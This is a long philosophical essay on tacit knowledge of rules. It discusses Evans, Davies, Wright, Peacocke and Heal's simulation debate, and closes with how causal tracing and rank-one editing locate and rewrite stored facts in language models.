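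They would also forget the language differently. If an injury destroys the word speaker's state for "a", she loses the ten sentences from "Fa" to "Oa" and keeps the other ninety. If it also destroys her state for "F", she loses nineteen, because "Fa" belongs to both groups. If it destroys one of the list speaker's states, she loses only one sentence, so she might lose "Fa" and still understand "Ga" and "Fb". If she lost ten sentences at random, it is extremely unlikely that all ten would contain "a". There are about 17 trillion ways to lose ten sentences out of a hundred, and all ten share a word in only twenty of them.

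Evans proposed learning and loss as evidence. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, describes a third kind of evidence, how a person's beliefs change together. Suppose both speakers discover that "Fa" is about Jack, not John. The word speaker's state for "a" changes, so she now takes "Ga" to mean that Jack is happy, even if nobody has mentioned that sentence to her. The list speaker still takes "Ga" to be about John until someone corrects her about that sentence.

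| | List speaker | Word speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying states | 100 | 20 |
| States behind each response | 1 | 2 |
| Sentences understood after learning ten that include every word | 10 | 100 |
| Sentences lost with one state | 1 | 10 |
| Sentences reinterpreted when one state changes | 1 | 10 |

A pattern of loss is not conclusive by itself. If the list speaker's brain stores all its sentences about John side by side, a small injury could destroy ten separate states at once. Evans thought that a satisfactory account of the brain would settle such cases. Wright replies that scientists would use the evidence from learning and loss to choose that account in the first place, and that Evans does not explain when two brain states count as one. Still, the different kinds of evidence support each other. Storing the sentences side by side would explain why the speaker lost them together, but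 not why she had understood "Ga" the first time she heard it.

Quine worried about a harder choice than the one between a list and a word theory. He had already granted that nobody learns a natural language sentence by sentence, and he asked about two systems that both build sentences from parts and are both reasonably simple. Evans's method can distinguish between some of these as well. Suppose that "G" means happy and "O" means not happy. The word theory has a separate axiom for "O", on which "O" applies to anything that is not happy. On a rival theory, "O" applies to whatever "G" does not apply to. Both theories have twenty-one axioms and agree about all hundred sentences. But a speaker whose states match the rival theory relies on her state for "G" whenever she hears "O", so if she loses that state, she stops understanding twenty sentences instead of ten.

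If two theories differ only in notation and imply the same causes, evidence about causes cannot separate them, and Quine would be right that a speaker cannot tacitly know one rather than the other. Evans's answer therefore covers only differences between rules that correspond to differences in causes, but these are the ones that matter for explaining behaviour.

### Three grades of knowing a rule

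Davies developed Evans's suggestion into a general account in 1987. As Heal describes it, a person tacitly knows a theory if she has a separate inner element for each of its propositions. Each element must help cause her to move from explicit premises to explicit conclusions, and the causal relations between the elements must match the logical relations between the propositions. Robins calls this the mirroring constraint.

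The account applies to much more than meanings. Robins gives an example from Davies about reading aloud. A child who correctly pronounces "dancer", "delusional" and "doctrinarian" may have memorized the three words separately, or may have a single state that produces the opening sound whenever a word starts with d. The child tacitly knows the rule for pronouncing d only in the second case, although these words would sound the same in both.

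In 1990 Davies placed tacit knowledge between two other grades, conformity and explicit knowledge. Budding illustrates conformity, the weakest, with a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. If all the cats have pointed ears and slitted pupils, and all the dogs have floppy ears and round pupils, the network conforms to both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils could show which rule better describes the network's behaviour. Even then, Budding points out, the rule would describe what the network does without identifying anything inside it that explains why.

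Explicit knowledge is the strongest grade. A machine would have explicit knowledge of Evans's language if it looked up each word in a stored dictionary and then consulted a stored instruction for combining the words. The word speaker has tacit knowledge, because her twenty states serve the same function as the dictionary entries but she doesn't look them up. The list speaker only conforms to the word theory.

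Conformity is roughly what Quine calls fitting, but explicit knowledge requires less than what he calls guiding. Fodor's little man reads the instructions for tying shoes whenever he needs them, so the system knows them explicitly. But the person whose shoes he ties may be unable to recite them, and Quine would then deny that they guide her.

### Davies's three conditions

Budding sets out three conditions that Davies places on tacit knowledge. The first, semantic description, requires the system's inputs and outputs to register or represent something. In Evans's language, an input is a sentence the speaker hears, such as "Fa", and the output is her judgement that it is true if and only if John is bald. Both the list speaker and the word speaker meet this condition. A falling stone does not, because its position and speed do not represent anything, even though its motion fits a law. Davies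 does not say in detail what it takes for an input or output to represent something.

Describing inputs and outputs in this way also reveals patterns among them. For instance, ten of the hundred transitions lead from a sentence containing "a" to a judgement about John. The second and most important condition, causal systematicity, requires the transitions in such a pattern to share a component that, in Davies's words, "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". The word speaker's state for "a" is a causal common factor because it helps to produce all ten judgements about John. The list speaker has ten unconnected states instead, so she fails the condition. She may use a single search mechanism to find entries in her list, but it serves all hundred sentences and so does not correspond to the pattern of sentences about John.

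A system is causally systematic only relative to a pattern. A speaker might have a state for every word except the name "j" and have memorized the ten sentences containing "j" as set phrases. Her processing is systematic relative to the sentences with "a" but not relative to those with "j". Strictly, it is not systematic relative to the sentences with "F" either, because her state for "F" handles only nine of them and "Fj" has a separate state. It is systematic relative to a narrower pattern, in which "F" combines with any name except "j". A claim that a speaker or a network tacitly knows a rule should therefore specify the cases the rule covers, since a small exception can make the claim false.

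The third condition, syntactic structure, requires all the inputs that belong to a pattern to share a property that the system can recognize and that determines which mechanism processes them. Davies uses "syntactic" to mean a physical property of the input that determines its effects, such as the shape of a letter or the sound of a word, rather than a grammatical one. The word speaker meets this condition because every sentence about John contains the letter "a", which activates the right state. The list speaker hears the same letter, but it does not determine how she processes the sentence.

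Replacing the sentences with numbers shows what this condition adds. Suppose someone assigns the numbers 00 to 99 to the hundred sentences at random, and the speaker hears only the numbers. The ten numbers that mean something about John have no physical property in common, so the speaker would need a list of which numbers to send to a mechanism for John before that mechanism could operate. If the first digit always indicated the name and the second the predicate, the digits would serve as words and she could meet the condition again.

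Budding treats syntactic structure as a separate requirement. *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* (Schröder, 1998) describes Davies's argument that causal systematicity implies syntactic structure, and that thinking therefore requires a language of thought, an inner medium structured like sentences. Schröder objects that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to support this conclusion. The objection is plausible, because a shared feature that triggers a mechanism need not be a word in a sentence. Even if Davies were right, his argument would concern the inputs a rule applies to, not the form in which the system stores the rule.

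### Objections to the mirror requirement

Wright agrees that the evidence Evans describes would be highly significant, but asks why it should favour the word theory. Someone could keep the list of a hundred axioms and add notes about causes, such as "a single brain state helps to explain how the speaker understands every sentence containing 'a'". The annotated list would describe the causes correctly without any axiom about what "a" denotes.

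However, the notes leave out what the state contributes. Suppose the state changes and the speaker begins to take "Fa" to mean that Jack is bald. A researcher with the annotated list would expect the meanings of the other nine sentences to change too, but wouldn't know how. With an axiom for "a", the researcher can predict that all nine will now be about Jack. Someone could add a note that the state makes all ten sentences concern the same person, but that note would just restate the missing axiom.

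Wright also notes that Evans counts twenty states for a theory with twenty-one axioms. Anyone who has the twenty dispositions already understands every combination of a name and a predicate, so there is no further disposition for the axiom about combining them to describe. Yet without that axiom, nobody could derive the meaning of any sentence from the other twenty axioms. Wright concludes that Evans's dispositions are not a satisfactory interpretation of the axioms.

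Davies's causal common factors suggest a solution. A speaker might have a twenty-first mechanism that combines names with predicates and contributes to all hundred responses. If she lost it, she would still know whom "a" denotes and what "F" means, but she would not understand any sentences. In another speaker, the state for each predicate might also handle combining that predicate with names. A theory with only twenty axioms would describe her better. Its axiom for "F" would be that a sentence combining "F" with a name is true if and only if whatever the name denotes is bald. So whether the extra axiom describes anything depends on the speaker, and patterns of loss could help to show whether it does.

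Wright also worries that Evans's definitions are circular, because they define tacit knowledge of a name in terms of tacit knowledge of predicates, and tacit knowledge of a predicate in terms of tacit knowledge of names. Wright concedes that this reflects how people normally think of understanding a word, but he expects a good description of a disposition to specify independently what it is a disposition to do. A defender of Evans can describe all twenty states together instead of one at a time. There are two groups of ten states, each response has one cause from each group, and each state contributes to ten responses. This description does not mention tacit knowledge, so a researcher could check whether a speaker's states fit it before deciding what any of them stands for.

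Wright's remaining complaint is that, if Evans is right, nobody can choose the basic categories of a theory of meaning without data on how people learn and lose their language. Philosophers had mostly taken their categories from the logician Gottlob Frege and collected no such data. Wright acknowledges that this may only show that they had not accepted the right account. The need for data is hardly a problem for someone who studies an artificial network, since she can damage the network as often as she likes and record what it loses.

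Schröder's main objection is that Davies's criterion puts networks with distributed representation in the same class as look-up tables, which he finds counterintuitive. Davies denied that such networks have tacit knowledge because the pattern that represents a word changes with context. But a network can often respond sensibly to inputs it was not trained on, which a look-up table cannot do. Schröder therefore proposes a modified definition of causal systematicity. One could also keep Davies's definition and accept that a system can lack tacit knowledge of a rule without working like a look-up table.

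### Peacocke's level 1.5

In his own proposal, Wright compares the study of speakers with the study of homing pigeons. A researcher might first write a program that takes a description of what a pigeon can sense and works out which way it should fly, then try to discover how the bird's brain embodies this program. This does not require a separate brain state for each axiom, and Wright sees no reason to expect one. He admits, though, that someone urgently needs to clarify what it means for a system to "embody" information. Until then, Quine's question remains, because two different programs could give the pigeon the same directions.

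The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. Level 1 specifies the function the system computes, level 2 gives the algorithm it uses, and level 3 describes the hardware. In *Explanation in Computational Psychology* (1986), Christopher Peacocke proposed adding level 1.5, which specifies the information the algorithm draws on without giving its steps.

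The list speaker and the word speaker compute the same function, so they are alike at level 1. They differ at level 1.5, because only the word speaker draws on the information that "a" denotes John. Two word speakers differ at level 2 if one processes the name first and the other the predicate, because their algorithms are different, but they still draw on the same information. Level 1.5 thus captures the difference that interested Evans and ignores details that don't affect which theory a speaker knows.

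The level 1.5 account could differ from Davies's when a system stores the same information more than once. Suppose a speaker has two states for "a", one for use with the first five predicates and one for use with the other five. If she lost either state, she would stop understanding five sentences. All ten of her responses draw on the information that "a" denotes John, which seems to be enough at level 1.5. But no single mechanism underlies all ten, so on a strict reading of Davies she tacitly knows two narrower rules that happen to agree, not the single rule for "a".

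The strict reading matters because two states that hold the same information can change separately, even though a second copy doesn't add to that information, just as a second copy of a book doesn't add to what a library's books say. If the speaker learns from "Fa" that "a" is really Jack's name, she may change one state and not the other, and she will then take five of the sentences to be about Jack and five to be about John. The mirror requirement accounts for this possibility, which a description of the information alone would leave out.

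Peacocke's account also needs to explain what it is for an algorithm to draw on a piece of information. The list speaker's hundred states would not produce the right judgements unless "a" denoted John, so in a loose sense they contain that information too. The obvious way to exclude her is to require that the information have its own causal role in her responses. A defender of level 1.5 can allow several states to share that role, and so be more lenient than Davies about duplicates, but will still need facts about causes to distinguish the word speaker from the list speaker.

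## Whether an inner working model counts as knowledge

Stich and Nichols describe two ways for an aeronautical engineer to predict how a new plane will behave at a certain speed. She can calculate the answer from the plane's specifications and a textbook on aerodynamics, or she can build a model of the plane, put it in a wind tunnel and watch. The second method takes some theory too, because she has to decide which properties of the plane to copy. After that, she gets the answer from how the model behaves in the moving air, and she need not know why it behaves that way.

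She could also try either method in her head. If she memorized the textbook and practised enough, she might hardly notice that she was using it. Imagining the wind tunnel is less straightforward because an imaginary model, unlike a real one, does only what she imagines. Stich and Nichols argue that a correct prediction would be "magic" unless stored information about planes guided her imagination. Imagining the tunnel is therefore another way of using a tacit theory.

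By contrast, people who predict each other each have a real human mind to run. Off-line simulation would use that mind like a wind tunnel, which is why Stich and Nichols treat simulation as a rival to tacit theory. Heal replied that a real inner model would itself be a tacit theory. If she is right, a network might tacitly know about some part of the world simply by working like it.

### Thinking with models

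The idea that people think with inner models goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he suggested that an organism with a small-scale model of the world in its head could try out actions there before risking them. The model need not look like the thing it models. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys that combines several regular motions much as the tides do.

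Philip Johnson-Laird developed the idea of an inner working model in *Mental Models* (1983). Suppose someone hears that the fork is to the left of the knife and the knife is to the left of the spoon. On his account, she can build an inner arrangement of the three items and read off that the fork is to the left of the spoon, without applying a rule of logic.

Stich and Nichols cite Johnson-Laird's work as an example of how a mind could store a theory without sentences or rules. They respond the same way to Goldman's appeal to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people answer some questions about the world by mentally simulating it. Stich and Nichols say that if people do this, they are using a tacit theory in the wide sense. Heal's case goes further, because the inner model she describes is itself a specimen of the thing it predicts.

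### The spare heart

Heal imagines a person who carries a spare heart, which can be fed pretend inputs to see what it does. The person learns that a man has just climbed three flights of stairs and wonders what his heart will do. Mechanisms she is unaware of run the experiment on the spare heart, and an answer pops into her mind: his heart rate will rise to 120 beats per minute.

Heal's argument that this person has a tacit theory of hearts runs as follows:

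1. On Davies's account, a person tacitly knows a theory if she has separate inner causes that correspond to its separate statements and combine as the statements do.
2. The spare heart has several independent features, such as its size, its layout and the resilience of its muscle, and each helps to determine what the heart does.
3. A good theory of hearts would describe these features in separate statements.
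4. If one feature changed, all the verdicts that depend on it would change and the others would stay the same, just as if someone had altered one axiom of the theory.
5. Each feature therefore plays a causal role that matches the logical role of a statement, so the person tacitly knows the theory.
6. Because she uses the spare heart to predict other people's hearts, it encodes generalizations about hearts and not only facts about itself.

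A simplified calculation shows what the fourth step involves. A heart that expels 70 millilitres of blood per beat pumps 4.2 litres a minute at 60 beats a minute and 8.4 litres at 120. A larger heart that expels 90 millilitres per beat would pump 5.4 litres at 60 and 10.8 at 120. Changing the volume per beat would change the person's answers about blood flow at every heart rate, as changing one axiom would. A person who had memorized an answer for each rate would have to change them one by one.

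Heal thinks we should expect this result, because nothing could carry more information about a type of object than an object of that type, and philosophers who speak of tacit theories no longer require the information to take any particular form. She therefore applies the argument to minds. A person who carried a spare mind for predicting other people, or disconnected her own mind for that purpose, would have a tacit theory of minds. Simulation theorists would then be right about how people predict each other, but their opponents would also be right that people use a tacit theory. Philosophers call this the threat of collapse.

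### Truth and forgetting

Heal grants that the spare heart differs in at least two ways from ordinary examples of tacit knowledge, such as a speaker's knowledge of what words mean. A tacit theory in the form of an inner model seems guaranteed to be true, and it seems to make no sense to say that the person has forgotten part of it. Heal credits both points to Peacocke, but replies that they make the spare heart a superior kind of tacit knowledge, which is no reason to deny that it is tacit knowledge.

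On Heal's account, the guarantee of truth holds only if the spare heart resembles the hearts the person uses it to predict. If it has a leaky valve, her verdicts about healthy hearts will be wrong, and she will have no way to tell. The spare heart always shows its own behaviour accurately, but she carries it to learn about other hearts.

The point about forgetting is stronger. When Evans's word speaker loses her state for "a", she no longer understands ten sentences, and she may well notice. Damage to the spare heart would leave no such gap, because a damaged heart still responds to every input. The person would keep getting answers, some of them false. Artificial networks are similar. A network with one weight set to zero still gives an output for every input, so damage usually makes right answers wrong rather than leaving the network with no answer.

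### Drawing the line by location or format

If the spare mind and the disconnected mind both count as tacit theories, simulation no longer contrasts with using a theory, and there is nothing left to debate. Heal considers two ways to restore the contrast. One is to adopt Stich and Nichols's requirement that a theory lie outside the practical reasoning system. A spare mind would then be a theory, since it fits their description of a separate module without sentences or rules, but a disconnected mind would not.

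Heal doubts that anything central to the philosophy of mind depends on this distinction. Two people might make the same predictions with the same kind of machinery, but only the one who used a duplicate instead of borrowing her own would have a theory. Davies raises a similar worry in *The Mental Simulation Debate* (1994), the paper that prompted Heal's. If the practical reasoning system itself contains a psychological theory, opponents of simulation theory would have to claim that people have two copies of it, one for making decisions and one for predicting other people's. In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols themselves find such duplication implausible for grammar, agreeing that English speakers do not have one grammar for judging sentences and another for predicting how other speakers will judge them.

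If a person makes predictions with the same mechanism she uses to make her own decisions, an injury to it would impair both, whereas an injury to a duplicate used only for prediction would leave her decisions intact. This evidence would show which mechanism she uses, but not whether it amounts to knowledge.

The other way to restore the contrast is to require that a theory consist of sentence-like representations. Heal finds this more promising, because there are real questions about how sentences differ from pictures, diagrams and models. She thinks it would settle the debate only if philosophers could say clearly which representations count as theories, and if the brain clearly did or did not contain such representations. She expects many rival accounts of which representations count, and little reason to prefer one of them. On the second condition, she asks what would follow if the brain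 were "a great connectionist tangle".

Stich and Nichols had already declined to require that a theory be made of sentences, because evidence against such a theory would not support simulation. Davies makes the same objection to Goldman's proposal that a theory must contain causal generalizations. Both requirements make simulation less likely to collapse into theory, but they do so by narrowing what "theory" means.

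### Running the same process

Goldman had tried to keep simulation separate from theory in another way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had objected that nobody can simulate a suspension bridge in a high wind without knowing a lot about suspension bridges, and that the same must hold for minds. Goldman replied that only some simulations are theory-driven. A process-driven simulation, he said, needs no theory if the process driving it is the same as the one driving the target, or relevantly similar, and both start from the same or similar states. Davies quotes these two conditions.

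These conditions explain how a simulation can succeed when the person running it consults no theory, but they leave open whether the process itself embodies one. Davies points out that a process can match both the target's process and the steps of a proof in psychological theory. Wherever two proofs share an axiom, the two corresponding simulations might share a mechanism, which is his criterion for tacit knowledge.

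Davies hoped to avoid the collapse by restricting what the simulator's thoughts are about. If a woman predicts a friend by imagining "I believe that it is raining", her thoughts are about beliefs, and a mechanism that leads from one such thought to another could embody a psychological theory. But if she just imagines that it is raining, her thoughts are about the weather, so Davies concludes that the mechanism connecting them would not embody a psychological theory.

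Davies and Stone, in *Mental Simulation, Tacit Theory, and the Threat of Collapse* (2001), develop this defence with an example that Robins describes. Vincent knows that Yvonne believes "A or B" and "not B", and he wants to know whether she believes A. He entertains the same two thoughts, concludes that A, and attributes this conclusion to Yvonne. He has to assume that her mind works like his, and most simulation theorists accept that this is a small piece of psychological theory. But his reasoning from the two thoughts to A draws only on tacit knowledge of a rule of logic, which is different from knowing that people typically follow that rule.

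Heal had already objected that this looks at too small a part of the process. Vincent begins with a thought about what Yvonne believes and ends with another. The pattern that needs explaining connects these two thoughts, whatever he imagines in between.

Her objection seems right, because Davies's account always credits knowledge relative to a pattern, and Vincent's mechanism for reasoning with "or" belongs to two patterns. When he works out where he left his keys, the mechanism leads from thoughts about the keys to a conclusion about them, and relative to that pattern it embodies a rule of logic. The mechanism also helps him predict Yvonne, by leading from her beliefs to a further belief of hers. Relative to this second pattern, it combines with the steps that take up her beliefs and attribute the result to her, and together they embody a principle about how people reason. Davies could insist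 that only the narrower description counts, but his definition of tacit knowledge does not require this.

Robins also accepts the collapse, for a different reason. Suppose Yvonne wants to visit the zoo and believes that she will go if it is sunny. Vincent's prediction will depend on whether she believes it is sunny or merely wants it to be, so he has to keep track of which states are beliefs and which are desires. Robins concludes that his simulation must use psychological information. This is less convincing than Heal's objection. When Vincent makes his own decisions, his mind treats beliefs and desires differently even if he never thinks "this is a desire". A simulation could keep pretend beliefs apart from pretend desires in the same way. In *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation*, Ravenscroft, who defends simulation, finds little risk of collapse when people simulate someone's reasoning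 about facts, but he thinks the risk is very great for decisions if, as Hume held, a decision requires a desire as well as a belief.

Other simulation theorists blame Davies's account of tacit knowledge. Robins quotes Gregory Currie and Ravenscroft, who take Heal's result as a refutation of that account, and Goldman, who says any account with this result is implausible because theory and simulation are clearly different. Robins answers that whether they are clearly different is the point in dispute, and that critics should offer a better account of tacit knowledge before discarding this one. She also discusses a proposal by Wringe, who accepts the collapse but thinks simulation could still be the deeper explanation. Simulating implies having a tacit theory, but the reverse does not hold. So saying that someone tacitly knows a theory does not specify what sort of mechanism embodies it.

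### When there is no theory to match

Heal does not think that simulation has to collapse into tacit knowledge of a theory. Her argument assumes that the inner model matches a theory that people could know and that yields specific predictions. There may well be such a theory of hearts, but she suspects that people can state only truisms about minds, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. If there is no humanly knowable theory of what a particular set of beliefs will lead to, the argument from successful prediction to tacit knowledge fails.

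She prefers to understand simulation as a claim about people's abilities, not about mechanisms in the brain. On this view, the ability to think about someone's thoughts about babies or bank rates is an extension of the ability to think about babies or bank rates. She believes philosophers may be able to show this without experiments.

Nichols and Stich reply in *Rethinking Co-cognition* with the example of Jack, an atheist who cannot make sense of his friend Pam's New Age religion. If someone tells him enough of her beliefs, he can work out what else she will believe, although her words mean nothing to him. Heal answers that he still grasps the logical form of her beliefs. Nichols and Stich argue that Heal's claim is false even if grasping the logical form is enough, and that it is true only on a weaker reading that nobody has disputed.

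Her point about missing theories matters beyond this dispute. On Davies's account, tacit knowledge is always knowledge of a particular theory or rule, but a working model can be accurate even if nobody can state a theory of what it models. For example, a network that predicted the weather well might have a causal structure that matches no rules a meteorologist could write down. Davies's account would then give no reason to credit the network with tacit knowledge.

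### Three hard cases

The heart in a person's chest has the same separate features as the spare one, so if structure were enough, everyone would tacitly know a theory of hearts from birth. Heal's argument avoids this because she counts information as available to a person only if the person can easily extract it. Nobody can use the heart in her chest to answer questions, so a condition of use excludes it. The condition can't require constant use, though. The word speaker knows what "a" denotes while she is asleep, and if a network knows anything, it presumably still knows it when nobody is running it. It is enough that the system would draw on the inner item if a question came up.

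Robins writes that Davies and Stone exclude such cases by limiting tacit knowledge to systems that represent something, as does Peacocke. An ordinary heart represents nothing, so this limit excludes it. The spare heart is harder to judge. The person's question and her answer both represent something, but the heart between them might be only a pump. If only the question and answer have to represent something, she still has a tacit theory. If what happens in the heart must do so too, it matters whether the pretend input it receives represents three flights of stairs. The same choice arises for a language model, whose inputs and outputs are words but whose activations may or may not represent anything.

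An orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, is a second hard case. Each planet might have its own wheel, with Jupiter's 83-tooth wheel driven by a 7-tooth wheel that turns once for each Earth year. Jupiter then goes round once every 83/7 years, or about 11.86, which is very close to the real figure. If someone replaces Jupiter's wheel with one of 82 teeth, the orrery gets Jupiter wrong and every other planet right. Its structure therefore mirrors a list of separate statements about the planets, and it can be wrong, as such statements can. Yet few people would say that it knows any astronomy. It answers no questions itself, and an astronomer consults it much as she would a book. The condition of use therefore excludes the orrery too, provided that the system that uses the model gets the credit for the knowledge. If the astronomer had an orrery in her head and could consult it without noticing,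 her case would be the same as the spare heart.

The third case is a network that learns to imitate a physical system, such as one trained on hospital records to predict what a heart will do. The table compares it with the other cases.

| Inner item | Structure matches a theory? | Does the system it belongs to use it to answer questions? | Can it be wrong? | Did it come from learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
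| Heart in the chest | Yes | No | No, it makes no predictions | No |
| Spare heart | Yes | Yes | Only about other hearts | No |
| Orrery on a table | Yes | No, an astronomer does | Yes, when someone reads it | No |
| Weights of a network trained on heart records | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Learning is the only one of these conditions that excludes the spare heart entirely, but it would also exclude too much. Stich and Nichols think that natural selection may have given children innate knowledge structures for grammar and for predicting people, and almost everyone would still call a grammar tacit knowledge if part of it were innate. The condition seems even stranger when applied to computers. If an engineer copies a trained network's weights to a new machine, the copy gives the same answers for the same reasons, although the new machine has never learned anything. To keep the condition,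 one would have to apply it to the history of the weights rather than the history of the machine.

Requiring that a model can be wrong rules out less than requiring that it be learned, but it does separate a specimen from an imitation. In their 1995 paper, Stich and Nichols discuss experiments in which the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues gave people a bogus test and told them they were unusually good or bad at a task. About an hour later, the researchers explained that the results were fake, but the subjects went on believing them. When Stich and Nichols described the experiment to students and asked what the subjects would say, most of the students guessed wrong. Stich and Nichols infer, as with the lottery tickets, that the students used a tacit theory with a gap in it. The psychologist Paul Harris objected that the students had heard about the test and the correction together, so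 they might have simulated the wrong situation. Stich and Nichols then told a handful of other students about the test first and the correction later. Most still guessed wrong, though Stich and Nichols admit that this was not a controlled study.

Whatever explains the effect, a person with a spare mind could have run the experiment on that mind and got the right answer, even if no psychologist had discovered the effect. A specimen has all the quirks of its kind, known or unknown, whereas a trained network has at most those it picked up in training. If the hospital records covered only patients at rest, the network might predict very poorly what happens on the stairs, but the spare heart would speed up. In this respect the network is more like a theory than like Heal's inner model, because it can fail to cover part of its domain.

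But Heal's argument depends most on the spare heart having the right structure, which she can assume because it is a heart. Training a network to match a heart's behaviour does not guarantee that the network has the right structure. One network might multiply the heart rate by a single inner quantity that corresponds to the blood expelled per beat. Another might give the same answers using three unrelated sets of weights for slow, moderate and fast rates. Altering the inner quantity in the first network would shift its answers by the same proportion at every rate, but altering any single quantity in the second would not. On a strict reading of Davies, then, only the first could tacitly know the general rule.

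## Whether facts stored in language models meet Davies's conditions

Davies argued in 1990 that networks with distributed representation do not have tacit knowledge because they lack syntactic structure. This condition requires all inputs belonging to a pattern to share a property that sends them to the same mechanism. Language models also use distributed representation, so the argument seems to apply to them. Budding replies that language models can meet a weaker version of the condition. She also cites experiments in which researchers rewrote single facts in a model's weights, and takes them as preliminary evidence that some models have tacit knowledge.

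### The pattern for "coffee"

An ordinary program uses the same symbol for coffee in every context, but in a network with distributed representation, the pattern for coffee changes with the context. Smolensky described a network that represents various scenarios involving coffee but has no single pattern for coffee itself. In such a network, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs somewhat from the one in "a cup of coffee."

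Davies's objection has four steps:

1. The pattern for "coffee" differs between contexts, so inputs about coffee have no pattern in common.
2. The pattern that an input produces determines which mechanism processes it.
3. Nothing therefore ensures that all inputs about coffee engage the same mechanism.
4. Without a shared mechanism there is no causal common factor, and so no tacit knowledge of a rule about coffee.

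The third step does not follow from the first two. Suppose the pattern for "coffee" is (0.8, 0.4) in one sentence and (0.6, 0.7) in another, while the pattern for "gravel" is (0.2, 0.1). A unit that responds when the two numbers add up to more than 1 will respond to both coffee patterns but not to the gravel pattern. The coffee patterns differ, but they share the property of having a sum above 1, and the unit's response depends on that property. Davies's conclusion holds only if the shared property has to be an identical pattern.

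He thought rules had some use in describing networks, but that descriptions of networks in terms of tacit knowledge are only approximately true. He linked this to the networks' lack of syntactic structure. His disagreement with Budding is thus partly about how good an approximation has to be.

### Nearness in place of identity

Budding's weaker condition requires inputs with similar meanings to fall close together in embedding space, where the numbers in an embedding serve as coordinates. She relies on the distributional hypothesis, an idea from 1950s linguistics that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Training gives such words similar embeddings. The model then tends to process nearby inputs similarly, so one mechanism can handle all of them even if no two are identical.

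Budding concedes more than she needs to about repeated words. A GPT-style model starts from each token's static embedding and adds numbers that encode the token's position. Sentences containing "coffee" therefore do share an identical property before the attention layers act on them.

However, that stage is too early for most facts. For example, "Eiffel Tower" and "Tokyo Tower" end in the same word, so a network can find the right city only after it has combined "Tower" with the word before it. The combined pattern varies with the rest of the text, so Budding's argument at this later stage relies on the patterns being near one another.

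Closeness between embeddings may help a network recognize similar inputs, but it is less suited to determining which mechanism processes them. The embeddings of the Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are probably close, because both are famous landmarks in European capitals and people write similar sentences about them. Yet the network has to place one in Paris and the other in Berlin. Closeness is a matter of degree, so it does not by itself set the boundary that a rule about the Eiffel Tower needs between the inputs it covers and the rest.

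For any set of inputs, even ten sentences picked at random, some region of the space contains those inputs and no others. So if a defender of Budding defines the boundary as a region that contains all the inputs about the Eiffel Tower and no others, that region matters only if the network's processing responds to it, as the unit above responds to sums greater than 1. Whether it does is a causal question, so nobody can establish the weakened condition first and look for causal common factors afterwards. The same interventions have to support both claims, and Budding uses them for both.

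### Feedforward layers as memories

The experiments build on Geva and colleagues' proposal, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), that a transformer's feedforward layers work as a memory. Each layer has two sets of weights. The first turns a token's list of numbers into a key, a pattern that identifies what the input is about. The second turns the key into a value, which the network adds to the token's list. Budding reports that the memories Geva and colleagues found seemed to correlate with patterns people can recognize, such as TV series, time ranges and the word "press".

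In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to single facts. They treated the second set of weights as a table of numbers, W, that produces a value when multiplied by a key. Each number in the value comes from multiplying one row of W by the key, number by number, and adding the results. Suppose W has the rows (4, 2) and (1, 5), the key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0), and the key for the Brandenburg Gate is (0, 1). The Eiffel Tower then gives (4, 1), which stands for Paris in this example, and the Brandenburg Gate gives (2, 5), which stands for Berlin. W contains both associations, although none of its entries is labelled with a landmark's name.

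Describing a layer as an associative memory proves little by itself. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains that researchers can treat any linear transformation this way, and applies the same technique to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. If every table of weights can be described as a memory, evidence that a particular table stores facts has to come from interventions.

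### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng and colleagues first looked for the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the researchers record all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
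3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back some of the clean activations, at one token and in one part of the network.

In one such case, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researchers then measured how much of the lost probability the third run restored.

The main experiment used GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and 1,000 factual statements. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of these points. At that token, restoring feedforward activations recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention activations recovered only 1.6.

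The researchers then restored clean states while keeping the feedforward layers corrupted. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, which means that those states had worked through later feedforward layers. Restoring states in higher layers had nearly the same effect as before. When the researchers kept the attention layers corrupted instead, they saw no such difference between lower and higher layers. They concluded that feedforward layers in the middle of the network recall properties of the subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

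Tracing provides evidence about facts the model learned in training, because it restores only activations the model itself produced. But Davies's condition concerns whether different inputs rely on a common mechanism. Averaging over 1,000 statements locates the layers usually involved in recalling facts. It does not show that ten wordings of one fact rely on the same mechanism in those layers.

### Rewriting a fact

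To test the memory hypothesis, Meng and colleagues changed the weights of a single feedforward layer so that the model would give a new answer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), has three steps.

First they find the key for the subject by running the model on the subject's name after 50 random openings of two to ten tokens and averaging the resulting keys. They average because the key varies with the preceding words, the same shift with context that Davies described. Next they search for a value that, when the layer produces it, makes the model give the new answer. The search penalizes values that change how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a building. Finally they calculate new weights that pair the key with the new value and disturb the other stored pairs as little as possible.

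If k is the averaged key and v the new value, the new weights are

W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk),

where C records how keys vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text. The expression v − Wk is the correction, the difference between the value the researchers want and the value the layer now gives.

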